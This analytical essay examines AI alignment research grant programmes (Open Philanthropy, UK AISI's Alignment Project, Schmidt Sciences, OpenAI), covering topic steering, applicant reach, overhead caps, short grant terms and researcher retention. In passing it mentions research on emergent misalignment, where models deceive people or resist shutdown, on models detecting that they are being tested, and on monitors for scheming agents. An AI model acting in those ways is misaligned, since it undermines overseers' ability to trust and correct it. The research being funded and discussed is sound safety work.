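In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas for applicants. It put a star beside the 8 it was especially eager to fund and a dagger beside 3 for which it would set a high bar. It asked applicants considering several areas to avoid those with a dagger and, ideally, choose one with a star.

| Cluster | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
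| Sophisticated misbehavior in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Model transparency, which includes interpretability, had the most research areas, but Open Philanthropy starred only one of them, using interpretability on realistic tasks. It starred this area because it knew of few cases in which interpretability had beaten simpler methods that don't examine a model's internals. Where researchers still wanted to develop new methods, it hoped to "diversify" beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied approach.

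A language model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each component will match something a person can recognize, such as a mention of money or a mistake in code.

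Sparse coding, the agenda built around this method, was still the second largest in Arb's review. This ranking doesn't show that applicants ignored the request, because applications closed only in mid-April 2025 and many of the papers Arb counted must have been under way before any grant money arrived. Arb's figures come closer to describing the field as it was before the grants, which Open Philanthropy was trying to change.

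One award, for Huan Sun's project on computer-use agents at Ohio State, closely fits a starred topic. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in situations that arise in ordinary use and lead an AI agent to do harm. Sun's project studies such situations, though it is close to her earlier work.

The daggers may have had the opposite effect to the one Open Philanthropy wanted for interpretability. They marked new kinds of language model that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and completely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy thought there was a real possibility that no existing approach would work for superintelligence, yet it set a high bar for new ones. The high bar is defensible because most new approaches will fail and 300 words leave little room to explain one. But an applicant who followed the advice would have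 moved away from new ideas and towards topics that already had methods and researchers.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and didn't present it as a ranking of what mattered most. Applicants still have good reason to choose topics from the list, because evaluators are more likely to see the value of a proposal on a subject they understand.

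### AISI's underrated areas

AISI used questions organized by discipline to steer applicants toward areas it thought underrated. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a listing for grant seekers, gives the areas in AISI's order, from most theoretical to most empirical. The first seven are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, guarantees for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and cognitive science. These are followed by interpretability, benchmark design, and methods for further training of finished models.

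"Underrated" fairly describes most of the first seven. It fits interpretability less well, because interpretability makes up most of the white-box work, which is a quarter of Arb's list. But AISI may have had neglected questions within interpretability in mind.

AISI also covered some areas in much more detail than others. In its introduction to The Alignment Project on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, AISI explained that this mostly reflected what its own teams and collaborators had worked on. Many of the questions were therefore about scalable oversight and debate. On its page for economists, AISI recommended papers on debate going back to 2018. It asked readers not to treat the extra detail as a sign of importance, but a topic with a reading list and a dozen open questions is still easier to apply for.

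Applicants could also propose other topics. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* referred them to lists of further ideas by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, whose interests were already well represented in the field.

The AI Security Institute says its 60 winning projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but doesn't say how many belong to each. It describes the projects on mechanism design and on Silverstein's optimizer, as well as one by LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.

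Winners' institutions have described some of the funded projects. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned AI system, according to Stanford MS&E. John Duchi leads a second project, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. In Germany, the ELLIS Institute (2026) announced a grant that will pay five researchers for two years to study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it.

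These six projects can't represent all 60, but they allow a rough comparison with Arb's review. The matches in the third column are approximate.

| Project | Winners' main field | Closest agenda in Arb's review | Outputs in that agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Machine learning | Scientist AI | 2 |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Statistics | Data quality for alignment | 5 |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Management science and engineering | Formal models of AI behavior | 10 |
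| Test awareness | Machine learning | Tests of situational awareness | 11 |
| Mechanism and information design | Economics | Game theory for multiple AI systems | 12 |
| Energy Conserving Descent | Physics | How networks develop during training | 14 |

None of the six projects belongs to one of the five biggest agendas in the review, and the average agenda has about ten outputs. This is encouraging for AISI, but the evidence is weaker because AISI picked three of the projects to illustrate the range of its portfolio. The table also can't show whether applicants avoided the crowded topics or AISI rejected most of the applications on them. AISI could settle this by publishing a count of its 800 expressions of interest by research area.

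### Why a familiar topic can be the better bet

A student who chooses a popular interpretability method can download other people's code and trained models, and might have a paper within months. On a topic with no accepted test, she would first have to convince readers that her measure of progress made sense. Even interpretability had too few such tests in 2025, when Open Philanthropy asked for standard challenges to make methods easier to compare.

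A theorist may also worry that the machine learning researchers reading her proposal won't follow a proof or see why it matters. The UK government lists the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser on the Alignment Project's advisory board, alongside machine learning researchers such as Zico Kolter. Names like Goldwasser's might reassure theorists, although AISI asked expert reviewers and a separate board to assess full proposals.

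An example with invented chances and costs shows how strong the pull of a familiar topic can be. Suppose an applicant values an award at £450,000, the Alignment Project's average. On a familiar topic she has an 8 percent chance of winning, and preparing the proposal takes £10,000 worth of her group's time. An unfamiliar topic has less competition, so her chance is 15 percent, but she needs £60,000 worth of reading and trial experiments before she can write anything credible. Her expected gains are:

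Familiar topic: 0.08 × £450,000 − £10,000 = £26,000

Unfamiliar topic: 0.15 × £450,000 − £60,000 = £7,500

The applicant chooses the familiar topic, although her odds would be almost twice as good on the other one. Crowding is also slow to correct itself. The success rate on the familiar topic would have to fall to 3.9 percent before the two topics were equally attractive to her, so the number of applicants could double without making her switch.

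A funder could change her mind by raising her chance of success on the unfamiliar topic to just over 19 percent, which is roughly the purpose of a star. It could also cut the cost of preparation from £60,000 to less than £41,500. A good guide to the open questions might well save that much, since £18,500 pays for only a few months of a junior researcher's time. Larger awards would also work if they exceeded about £714,000 on both topics.

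The example treats preparation as wasted if she doesn't win the grant. If what she learns is worth £20,000 to her either way, the unfamiliar topic comes out slightly ahead, at £27,500. But a professor can't keep the grant money, so she may value it at much less than its face value. If she values each pound at 50 pence, the familiar topic is still worth £8,000 to her, while the unfamiliar one leaves her £26,250 worse off.

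Which topics are easy depends on what each applicant finds familiar. For a complexity theorist, debate might be the £10,000 topic and sparse autoencoders the £60,000 one. A call that attracts people from ten disciplines can therefore cover a wide range of topics even if every applicant chooses an easy one. This is a good reason to prefer AISI's method to Open Philanthropy's stars, which mainly help people who could already work on several of the topics. However, AISI's method also makes relabeling easy.

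### Wentworth's streetlight

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the problem goes far beyond grant applications. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post from December 2024, he compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He argued that most researchers were working on problems because they were easy to make progress on, and that these problems were unlikely to decide whether humanity survives.

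Part of his explanation is selection. As an invented example, suppose 100 people enter the field, half working on hard problems and half on easy ones. After two years, one in ten of the first group has results, compared with one in two of the second. If funders renew only the grants of people with results, 5 people continue on hard problems and 25 on easy ones. The 25 then train the next newcomers and review their proposals. Easy problems could come to dominate a field this way without anyone changing their mind about what matters.

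Wentworth also thought that people start on a hard problem, make no progress, move to something more manageable, and persuade themselves that it was important all along. His remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical skills of a physics postdoc, who would have a better chance of making progress. AISI was looking for similar people, but a grant of a year or two puts them under the same pressure to produce something quickly.

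Wentworth has a stake in this argument because he works on natural abstractions, a theory of how different minds come to organize the world into the same concepts. Arb lists 10 outputs on it and 44 on sparse coding. The gap fits his account, but it doesn't show that four times as many people work on sparse coding, because hard theoretical problems probably yield fewer papers per person.

Open Philanthropy shared some of his worry. Its call gave two purposes for funding research: making AI systems of roughly human ability safe, and finding techniques that would still work on far more capable ones. It expected many techniques that served the first purpose to fail at the second, because they rely on the AI being unable to completely outsmart people. It thought the second purpose would require fundamental theory. Yet most of the areas it starred were ones where researchers can run experiments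 on existing models.

Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how much researchers can learn about later models by studying today's. If researchers can keep human-level systems under control, those systems could help with the harder theory, so work on the first purpose would contribute to the second. If the dangerous failures appear only in systems that can outwit their overseers, a large literature on today's models might give false confidence.

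Concentration can also make research faster. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Arb describes it as a new agenda that quickly produced a lot of exciting work, and lists 17 outputs, nearly three times as many as for debate. When many groups study the same effect, they can reuse each other's models and catch each other's mistakes, while an error by the only person working on a topic might go unnoticed for years.

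Having many researchers work on a method can even help a field abandon it. It probably took many interpretability researchers to establish how seldom their methods beat simpler techniques, and Open Philanthropy needed that knowledge to decide which topics to star. This argument for crowded topics is strongest where researchers can agree on whether an idea has succeeded. It does less to justify another paper on a method whose usefulness is still in doubt after 44 papers.

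A funder that wanted more people to work on hard problems would also have to change how it judges applicants, because someone who has spent two years failing to solve one may have no earlier work to list on a form like AISI's.

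## Who entered the field, and how universities responded

Entering alignment can mean applying for a grant, winning one, or staying in the field after the funding ends. A call can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an economist whose idea AISI rejects may keep working on it, and one who wins a grant may write a single paper about AI and then return to studying auctions.

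The Alignment Project did best at attracting applications, which the AI Security Institute received from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The grant winners came from far fewer countries. It is too early to know how many of them will stay in the field, because a two-year grant announced in February 2026 runs into 2028.

### How the calls reached researchers

Professors often learn of funding calls through their university's research office, whose staff look for funders, check budgets and submit applications for the university. Northwestern University's notice *OpenAI* summarized the call for OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and named a staff member to contact. The University of Nairobi's notice *Super alignment Fast Grants* repeated OpenAI's assurance that applicants needed no experience in alignment.

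Some calls spread with even less effort. Five weeks before the deadline, Narayanan (2025, *request-for-proposals-technical-ai-safety-research*) forwarded part of Open Philanthropy's text to a mailing list at Auburn University in Alabama. The extract included the line encouraging people to apply even if they had barely thought about the topics.

For Schmidt Sciences' main 2026 call, some universities set their own earlier deadlines. Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* (2026) asked for applications by 10 May, a week before the funder's deadline. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI* page required final versions of all documents by 8 May. It also told interested staff to fill in a request form immediately so the university could assign them an administrator. The call had a single stage, so applicants needed a complete proposal and budget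 from the start.

AISI let applicants submit an expression of interest before their university had approved anything, although it advised them to involve the research office early. A professor who was only curious about alignment could therefore express interest without first persuading an administrator.

A university's notice can also narrow a call's audience. Tel Aviv filed the Schmidt call under engineering and exact sciences, so an economist browsing by faculty might have missed it, even though one of its three aims included the risks of interacting AI systems, which game theorists are well equipped to study. Oregon State University labeled the call "AI, Machine Learning" in its notice, *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, and passed on Schmidt Sciences' preference for proposals from several laboratories working together, which may put off newcomers who don't yet know anyone in the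 field.

Six days after the Alignment Project opened, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) advertised it in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) and announced up to $1 million for Canadian projects.

Universities seem to have handled these calls much like any other source of outside funding. Notices of the calls reached places with no particular reputation in alignment, which fits the wide spread of AISI's applicants, but nobody seems to have counted how many people applied because of a notice.

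### Why a 10 percent cap matters to a university

A research grant pays for direct costs, such as a postdoc's salary or computing time, and the university usually adds a percentage for indirect costs. Many large American universities have negotiated rates above 50 percent with the federal government, while Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy allowed 10 percent.

Suppose a university normally adds 55 percent to direct costs, and the cap is also calculated on direct costs. A $1 million grant would divide as follows.

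| | At the university's usual rate | With a 10 percent cap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct research costs | $645,000 | $909,000 |
| Indirect costs | $355,000 | $91,000 |

The cap gives the professor $264,000 more for research. But if the university's rate reflects its real costs, $909,000 of research needs $500,000 of support, of which the grant pays only $91,000 and the university has to find the other $409,000. On a $5 million grant, the gap would be about $2 million.

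These figures probably overstate the loss. A building needs heating whether or not one more postdoc works in it, and universities usually exclude some direct costs, such as expensive equipment, when they calculate overheads. A theorist needs little more than an office, and a group that rents computing from a cloud company doesn't need a university machine room.

Even so, the cap on overheads gives a professor and her university different interests. She wants the grant because nearly all of it pays for research, while an administrator may prefer a government grant of the same size that pays more overhead. A rich university can cover the unpaid overheads from its endowment, but a poorer one may have to take the money from teaching or other research. The cap could therefore favor applicants from wealthy universities, though a funder that paid full overheads would get less research for the same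 money.

None of the notices suggests that a university refused to take part. Albany stated the cap plainly and still offered each applicant an administrator. The effect might be easier to see in applications for the largest awards, where the gap is greatest, but Schmidt Sciences hasn't published those numbers.

AISI offered more generous terms. It covered all eligible costs, including overheads that directly supported the project, such as rent and administration. Applicants could choose among three ways of calculating these overheads.

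### Independent researchers and small organizations

The AI Security Institute (AISI) invited newcomers to apply, but in its clarifications it required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organization for the whole grant. Doctoral students employed by their universities, as many are in the Netherlands, could therefore lead a project, while British students living on stipends usually couldn't.

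Independent researchers could apply, even alone. AISI said it would usually pair them with an organization to receive and manage the money, but would decide case by case. They could also join someone else's project as consultants. Either way, they needed an organization willing to take responsibility for their work. AISI hasn't said how many of its 60 projects involved independent researchers.

Payment in arrears was a bigger problem for small nonprofits than for universities. For example, a three-person group with a two-year grant of £450,000 might spend £18,750 a month. If AISI paid one month after each month ended, the group would always need to be able to cover two months of spending, or £37,500, itself. A university could easily provide that sum, but a new nonprofit might not have it. AISI would consider one payment in advance in exceptional cases, and it also checked that applicants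 were financially sound.

Organizations that sold goods or services in a competitive market had to consider UK subsidy law too. AISI could rule them out if they had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years. Even a charity might fall under this rule if it sold tests of AI models. Instead of a grant, companies could receive investment in exchange for shares.

Other rules made things harder for newcomers at universities. AISI wouldn't pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. Applicants had to pass all five of its criteria, so a strong idea couldn't make up for a weak team. AISI rejected about 700 applicants at the first stage without individual feedback. Even a two-sentence explanation might have helped a newcomer, such as an economist, return with a better idea.

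Most of these rules have sensible reasons. A government needs a legal body to sign the agreement and repay money if a project fails, and writing feedback for 700 people would have taken time from the 101 teams AISI had shortlisted. OpenAI and Open Philanthropy were more flexible and accepted individuals. Specialist organizations could also compete with universities for money. In the same round, the Frontier Model Forum funded both the California Institute of Technology and Apollo Research, which is developing monitors to catch AI agents that scheme.

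### From 42 countries to eight

The UK government confirmed that the Alignment Project's 60 winning projects came from eight countries, but didn't name the countries. Funders or universities have described projects from at least three of them: the United States, Canada and Germany.

Applicants from the other 34 countries won nothing, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Suppose every application had the overall 7.5 percent chance of success, and each of the 34 countries sent only one. The probability that all of them failed would be

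0.925³⁴ ≈ 0.07

or 7 percent. If they sent three each, it would be well under one in a thousand. Those applicants almost certainly had worse odds than average.

Their proposals may have been weaker, perhaps because they had fewer colleagues who knew the field. The track-record requirement would also have counted against people from countries where few groups work on AI safety. Money reserved for particular countries probably mattered as well. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects received $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second. The first year costs $660,000, so if CIFAR's $1 million is a firm limit, the remainder could pay for a second year of only two projects.

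A call can reach researchers in Nairobi without giving them a realistic chance of winning. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had even less geographic spread. Of the 24 recipients Good Ventures names, 20 worked in the United States, two in Canada, one in Britain and one in Israel.

### How many winners were new to alignment?

Public announcements identify ten of the 60 winning teams well enough for a rough count. In the count below, a team is experienced if, before applications closed in September 2025, at least one named member had published on alignment or AI safety, led a group working on it, or held a grant for it. LawZero is classified by its purpose as an organization instead.

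| Team | Experienced? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Yes | Founded to build safe AI systems |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Yes | Geiping already led a group working on safety |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Yes | Ganguli's grant from the 2021 call |
| Van Roy | Yes | Co-wrote a 2023 paper on flaws in training from human feedback |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | Yes | Van Roy |
| Jin | Yes | Co-wrote a 2024 study of cooperation among AI agents |
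| Bergemann and Morris | Apparently not | Economic theory |
| Kahn | Apparently not | Particle physics |
| Kong | Unclear | Statistics |
| Jiang | Unclear | Statistics |

At least six of the ten teams had some experience. This count is generous, because it includes any team with at least one experienced member. Duchi leads his project, for example, but it counts because of Van Roy's experience. If only the leaders' experience counted, the total would be closer to five.

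These ten teams are weak evidence about all 60. AISI chose three of them to show the range of its portfolio, a selection that probably favors unusual disciplines, and Canadian money paid for four others. The full list might contain a much larger share of established alignment researchers. Still, the ten teams show that outsiders won some of the awards.

The newcomers also seem to have brought methods that alignment lacked. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, will use simulated particle-physics data to study how AI systems learn. Researchers choose the underlying pattern in simulated data, so they can check whether a model learned it, whereas with ordinary text they rarely know what pattern the model should have found.

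Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is working on AI failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, 100,000 random tests have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. According to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Jiang is a fellow, she will use statistical tools that other fields have developed for rare events but AI researchers seldom use. Because the tools are new to the problem, this could be useful whether or not she had published on AI safety before.

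Counting winners across several funders would exaggerate how many people entered the field, because the same project or university could appear on several lists. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on adding alignment material to an intermediate stage of a model's training, acknowledges funding from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, one of the Alignment Project's backers, also runs its own £59 million program on AI safety. The University of Oxford (2025) reported that its researchers led two of the nine teams developing mathematical safety guarantees under that program.

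### What became of the 2021 recipients

The recipients of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call have had longer to show whether they would stay in the field. Good Ventures dates the award to April 2022, though some of the money came later. Good Ventures' May 2025 list includes Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, who wasn't on Open Philanthropy's March 2024 list.

Neither funder has reported what the recipients did next. The careers of seven well-known ones are public enough to give some idea.

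| Recipient and university at the time | Main subject before the award | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| David Bau, Northeastern | Interpretability | Stayed at Northeastern; leads a project, funded by NSF in 2024, that lets other researchers look inside large models |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | Alignment | Led an alignment group at MIT |
| David Krueger, Cambridge | Alignment | Advised the UK government task force that became AISI, then moved to Montreal |
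| Surya Ganguli, Stanford | Theory of brains and neural networks | Won an Alignment Project grant in 2026 |
| Samuel Bowman, NYU | How well AI systems understand language | Moved to alignment research at Anthropic |
| Roger Grosse, Toronto | How neural networks learn | Joined Anthropic's alignment research while remaining a professor |
| Chelsea Finn, Stanford | Robot learning | Co-founded a robotics company in 2024 |

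Six of the seven did alignment research after the award, while Finn's best-known later work returned to her earlier subject. Bau, Hadfield-Menell and Krueger had been working on closely related problems before the call opened, so the grant did not bring them into the field. Of the four who came from other subjects, Ganguli, Bowman and Grosse did substantial alignment work later.

These seven are also a poor guide to the other 17, because people who become prominent in alignment are much easier to follow than those who finish a grant and return to a field such as machine translation. The share of recipients who stayed could be anywhere from 25 percent, if all 17 left the subject, to 96 percent, if they all remained.

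Bowman is probably the best example of a newcomer whom a funding call may have brought in, though he might have moved into alignment without the grant. He had helped create some of the standard tests of language understanding, and by late 2022 he was publishing alignment research with Anthropic. AI companies were recruiting people like him at the time, and his interest in safety had been growing.

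Researchers who move to a company can stay in alignment, but their university may lose a supervisor. Anca Dragan, who wasn't among the recipients, spent eight years as a professor at Berkeley before moving to industry. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk announcing her decision, Dragan (2023) said that robotics had been "an excuse to do alignment in the near term". By then, some of her former students were running alignment groups. Universities can therefore lose a senior researcher and still have more people working on alignment than when she arrived, if she stayed long enough to train them.

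Researchers also move between universities. Krueger did, and Colin Raffel left the University of North Carolina for Toronto after the award. AISI would end its grant agreement if a winner changed university during a project, which makes an ordinary career move much riskier. This rule particularly affects junior researchers, who move most often and are still choosing a subject.

### New posts, but few signs of permanent ones

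Some grants pay for research posts, including five at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany. In Canada, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten one-year grants of $100,000, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers. If every project took two, the grants would support 20 researchers with only $50,000 each.

The Canadian posts came from a government program that began before the Alignment Project opened, so they weren't a response to AISI's call. AISI's money didn't create the groups in Tübingen either. Maksym Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi joined the institute there in September and October 2025, months before the awards. The institute had already decided to expand its work on AI safety, and the grant let its groups grow faster.

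No university seems to have announced a permanent professorship or center created because of one of these calls. That isn't surprising, because a professor may hold a post for 30 years, and a university that creates one for a two-year grant has to pay for the other 28. Departments could still fill an existing vacancy with someone who works on alignment. That would be a more lasting response than announcing an award, but it wouldn't appear on any funder's list.

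## Short grants and slow academic hiring

Alignment calls mostly fund six months to three years of work, while universities recruit students and professors once a year and expect them to stay much longer than that. Even if a department wants to hire someone for alignment, the grant may be half over before that person arrives.

| Grant or career stage | Typical length |
|---|---|
| Alignment Project, projects AISI funds directly | 4–6 months |
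| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, single projects | 6 months–2 years |
| OpenAI's Superalignment student fellowship | 1 year |
| Schmidt Sciences' main 2026 call | 1–3 years |
| Doctorate | 4–6 years |
| Faculty search, from advertisement to first day | About 1 year |
| Assistant professor's wait for a tenure decision | About 6 years |

The academic figures are typical of American universities, and British doctorates are usually a year or two shorter. Larger grants don't necessarily last longer. Schmidt Sciences set the same three-year limit for grants above $5 million as for those under $1 million.

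### A student who starts in 2026

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call opened in February and closed on 15 April. Suppose a professor applied just before the deadline to hire a doctoral student. Open Philanthropy recommended sending a full proposal within six weeks of an invitation, so on its timetable she could expect a decision around mid-August. Legal checks and a contract with the university might take until October.

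| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The call opens |
| October 2025 | The two-year grant begins |
| December 2025 | Applications for doctoral places close |
| Spring 2026 | The university admits the student |
| September 2026 | The student arrives, 11 months into the grant |
| October 2027 | The grant ends, early in the student's second year |
| 2031 | The student finishes a five-year doctorate |

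A 13-month grant covers less than a quarter of a five-year doctorate, and first-year courses take up much of the grant period. If a student costs $100,000 a year, a professor needs almost $400,000 from other sources before she can responsibly admit one.

A faster decision would make this worse. If the money had arrived in June 2025, the student would still have started in September 2026, but the grant would have ended nine months into her doctorate. Letting the professor delay the start until the student arrived would help, because the same two-year grant would then pay for 24 months of her doctorate. The AI Security Institute was willing to consider late starts for the Alignment Project, including for new professors who were still hiring, although it preferred projects to begin as soon as possible. It would also pay doctoral students for work on a project, but the money was "not intended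 to cover a full four-year PhD".

Hiring a professor takes even longer. A department usually needs approval for a post before it advertises in early autumn. If the department decided in October 2025, because of the grant, that it needed an alignment researcher, it would probably advertise in autumn 2026. The new professor would arrive in autumn 2027, just as the grant ended, and would come up for tenure in about 2033.

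### Who can do the work in time

A professor with a two-year grant will therefore look for someone who can start sooner. She can hire a postdoc at any time of year, but she still has to advertise, hold interviews and wait for the person's current contract to end. A student already in her laboratory can start the following week.

The table below shows how many months of productive work each choice leaves. It assumes that hiring a postdoc takes six months, that a new doctoral student arrives after eleven, and that anyone new to alignment needs six months to learn the subject.

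| Who does the work | 6-month grant | 1-year grant | 2-year grant | 3-year grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present student already on the topic | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Present student from another subject | 0 | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| New postdoc who knows alignment | 0 | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| New postdoc from another field | 0 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| New doctoral student | 0 | 0 | 7 | 19 |

Only people already working on the topic can produce anything on a six-month grant. Some of them will be in alignment groups that are short of money, so the grant may still add research. Others will relabel their existing work as alignment. With a grant this short, even an honest professor who would like to bring in a physicist has good reason to propose something her students are already doing.

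The physicist's disadvantage shrinks as grants get longer. She offers half as many productive months as the current student on a two-year grant, and two-thirds as many on a three-year one. These figures slightly understate what newcomers contribute, since they usually do something useful while they are learning. A postdoc who arrives with 18 months of funding left will probably start looking for her next job within a year, so the figures also overstate what postdocs contribute.

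Reassigning a current student also has a drawback that the table leaves out. A student two years into a doctorate on medical scans needs a coherent thesis, and a chapter on deceptive language models won't fit easily. A student who studies errors in language models could switch much more easily. Short grants therefore encourage moves between neighboring subjects, the kind outsiders find hardest to tell from relabeling.

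A professor can also spend a short grant on computing, which doesn't require going through an admissions committee. Open Philanthropy expected to decide faster on some grants for research expenses such as computing, and encouraged graduate students to apply if more computing would allow a more ambitious project. This is a sensible use of a short grant, but it helps most in a laboratory that already has people who know which experiments to run.

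The AI Security Institute's rules favored renting computers over buying them. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* required applicants to subtract from the purchase price whatever their equipment would be worth at the end of the project. A laboratory that bought machines for £100,000 and could sell them for £60,000 afterwards could claim only £40,000. That is fair to the taxpayer, but a group that rents has no machines left for its next project.

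### Why some Alignment Project grants were so short

The initial advice from the AI Security Institute (AISI) was even less suited to hiring. When applications opened on 30 July 2025, AISI recommended four to six months for every project and said it might allow longer ones case by case. Two weeks later, it recommended 6 to 24 months for projects in general but kept four to six months for those it funded itself. The cost rules assumed four to six months throughout, and AISI gave this as its reason for excluding equipment meant for long-term use.

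In a question for AISI's August webinar, one applicant pointed out that a start within two weeks of the decision left no time to recruit anyone. AISI answered that applicants could build recruitment into their timetables, and that it wouldn't reject an otherwise strong proposal just because the team needed to hire. But winners had to finish by the agreed date and tell AISI if they expected delays. AISI pays for work after it is done, so a post that stays vacant for six months brings in no salary money during that time.

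The British government's budget year may explain the shorter limit, though the AI Security Institute (AISI) hasn't given this as a reason, and its published rules set no date by which winners had to spend the money. Under AISI's timetable, the earliest winners would hear on 5 November and start in early December. A four-month project would then finish in early April, just after the government's financial year ends on 31 March. AISI also mentioned a future financial year as a possible reason for starting later.

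The other funders behind the Alignment Project may have had more freedom. The ELLIS Institute's grant runs for two years and the Canadian projects for one, with a possible second, so winners of the same call could make quite different hiring plans.

### Whether another grant will follow

A short grant matters less if the professor can count on renewing it. In the timeline above, she would need two more two-year grants to support the student until 2031. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance, the chance of getting both would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If each had a 70 percent chance, it would be 49 percent, and few professors would want to tell a new student that the funding was about as likely to run out as to last.

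OpenAI's student fellowship initially lasted one year, and OpenAI hoped to continue the program if it went well. OpenAI also planned to hold office hours for grant winners and put them in a shared chat group with its researchers. This contact might have been worth as much as the money to a student whose supervisor knew little about alignment.

Applications for the OpenAI grants closed on 18 February 2024, according to Northwestern University, and OpenAI had promised an answer within four weeks. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team and contributed to the grant announcement, left the company in mid-May. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work. A student whose fellowship began in April would have been about six weeks into it.

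The team had already had trouble getting resources. OpenAI created it in July 2023 and promised it, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team never received anything close to this. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One said OpenAI had never explained how it would count the 20 percent, so the company could have held most of it back until the fourth year. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

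If OpenAI's chief scientist couldn't rely on a public four-year promise, a graduate student had little reason to expect a grant to be renewed. There is no public sign that OpenAI took back any grants after it disbanded the Superalignment team. But the Superalignment grants don't seem to have had a second round, so anyone whose grant ran out in 2025 would have had to look elsewhere for funding.

OpenAI later resumed funding outside researchers, and in February 2026 it joined the Alignment Project's funders. That same month it disbanded the Superalignment team's successor, which had lasted 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). OpenAI's new safety fellowship runs for less than five months, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. A company can therefore fund outside research steadily even if each program is too short for a professor to plan around.

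In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the UK government both promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. In March, AISI still expected to reopen applications then, but by August it said a similar program was unlikely that year.

AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and resubmit them in future rounds. An economist who revised a proposal in the spring of 2026 would have had no round to submit it to. The change also affects winners. If a second round had followed the same timetable as the first, a team whose one-year project began in March 2026 would have known by November whether it had more money, early enough to keep its postdoc. AISI said that projects might receive additional funding, but didn't guarantee it.

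AISI may have had good reasons to change its plans, such as changes in its budget or staff. But professors have to decide whether to admit students before they know what a funder will do, and they will probably remember a cancelled round when a funder next announces plans for one.

### The pull of company salaries

Researchers with alignment skills can often earn far more at an AI company than at a university. The Counterfactual's salary estimate was for senior people, so suppose a new graduate could earn $300,000 at a company or $75,000 as a postdoc. Two years as a postdoc would cost her $450,000 in lost pay.

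Longer contracts wouldn't close the pay gap with companies, and over four years it would double. Some people will accept lower pay to choose their own research questions, and professors who do so also get job security. A postdoc on a short grant has neither a company's pay nor a professor's security, and may have to move to another city within two years. A longer contract would at least let her start a project that takes time.

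The end of a grant is also a natural time to leave academia. The student in the timeline would reach October 2027 with a year of alignment research behind her, no certain funding and possibly an offer from a company. If she took the offer and worked on alignment there, she would stay in the field, but the university would lose someone who might later have trained students.

However, a company job doesn't guarantee that a researcher can stay with a subject. The members of the Superalignment team kept their jobs when the company disbanded the team, and Leike wrote that they had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A tenured professor has more freedom to stay with a topic because no executive can reassign her, though she can't easily match a company's computing budget.

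### The case for short grants

A funder who expects powerful AI soon has good reason not to pay for a doctorate that ends in 2031. In December 2023, OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within ten years. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy thought it wise to prepare for AI systems that could take over most of knowledge workers' tasks "in just a few years".

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that a piece of alignment research will stop being useful, either because AI systems can do it better or because the danger has already arrived. Research that a postdoc finishes two years after the grant begins has a 64 percent chance (0.8²) of still being useful, while a thesis that a student finishes after six years has a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶). If the annual risk is only 5 percent, the chances are 90 and 74 percent. How long a funder thinks it should fund people therefore depends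 heavily on how fast it expects AI to progress.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the student, who will probably publish papers well before 2031. But her supervisor also has to spend time teaching her, and if only a few years remain, that time might do more good spent on the supervisor's own research.

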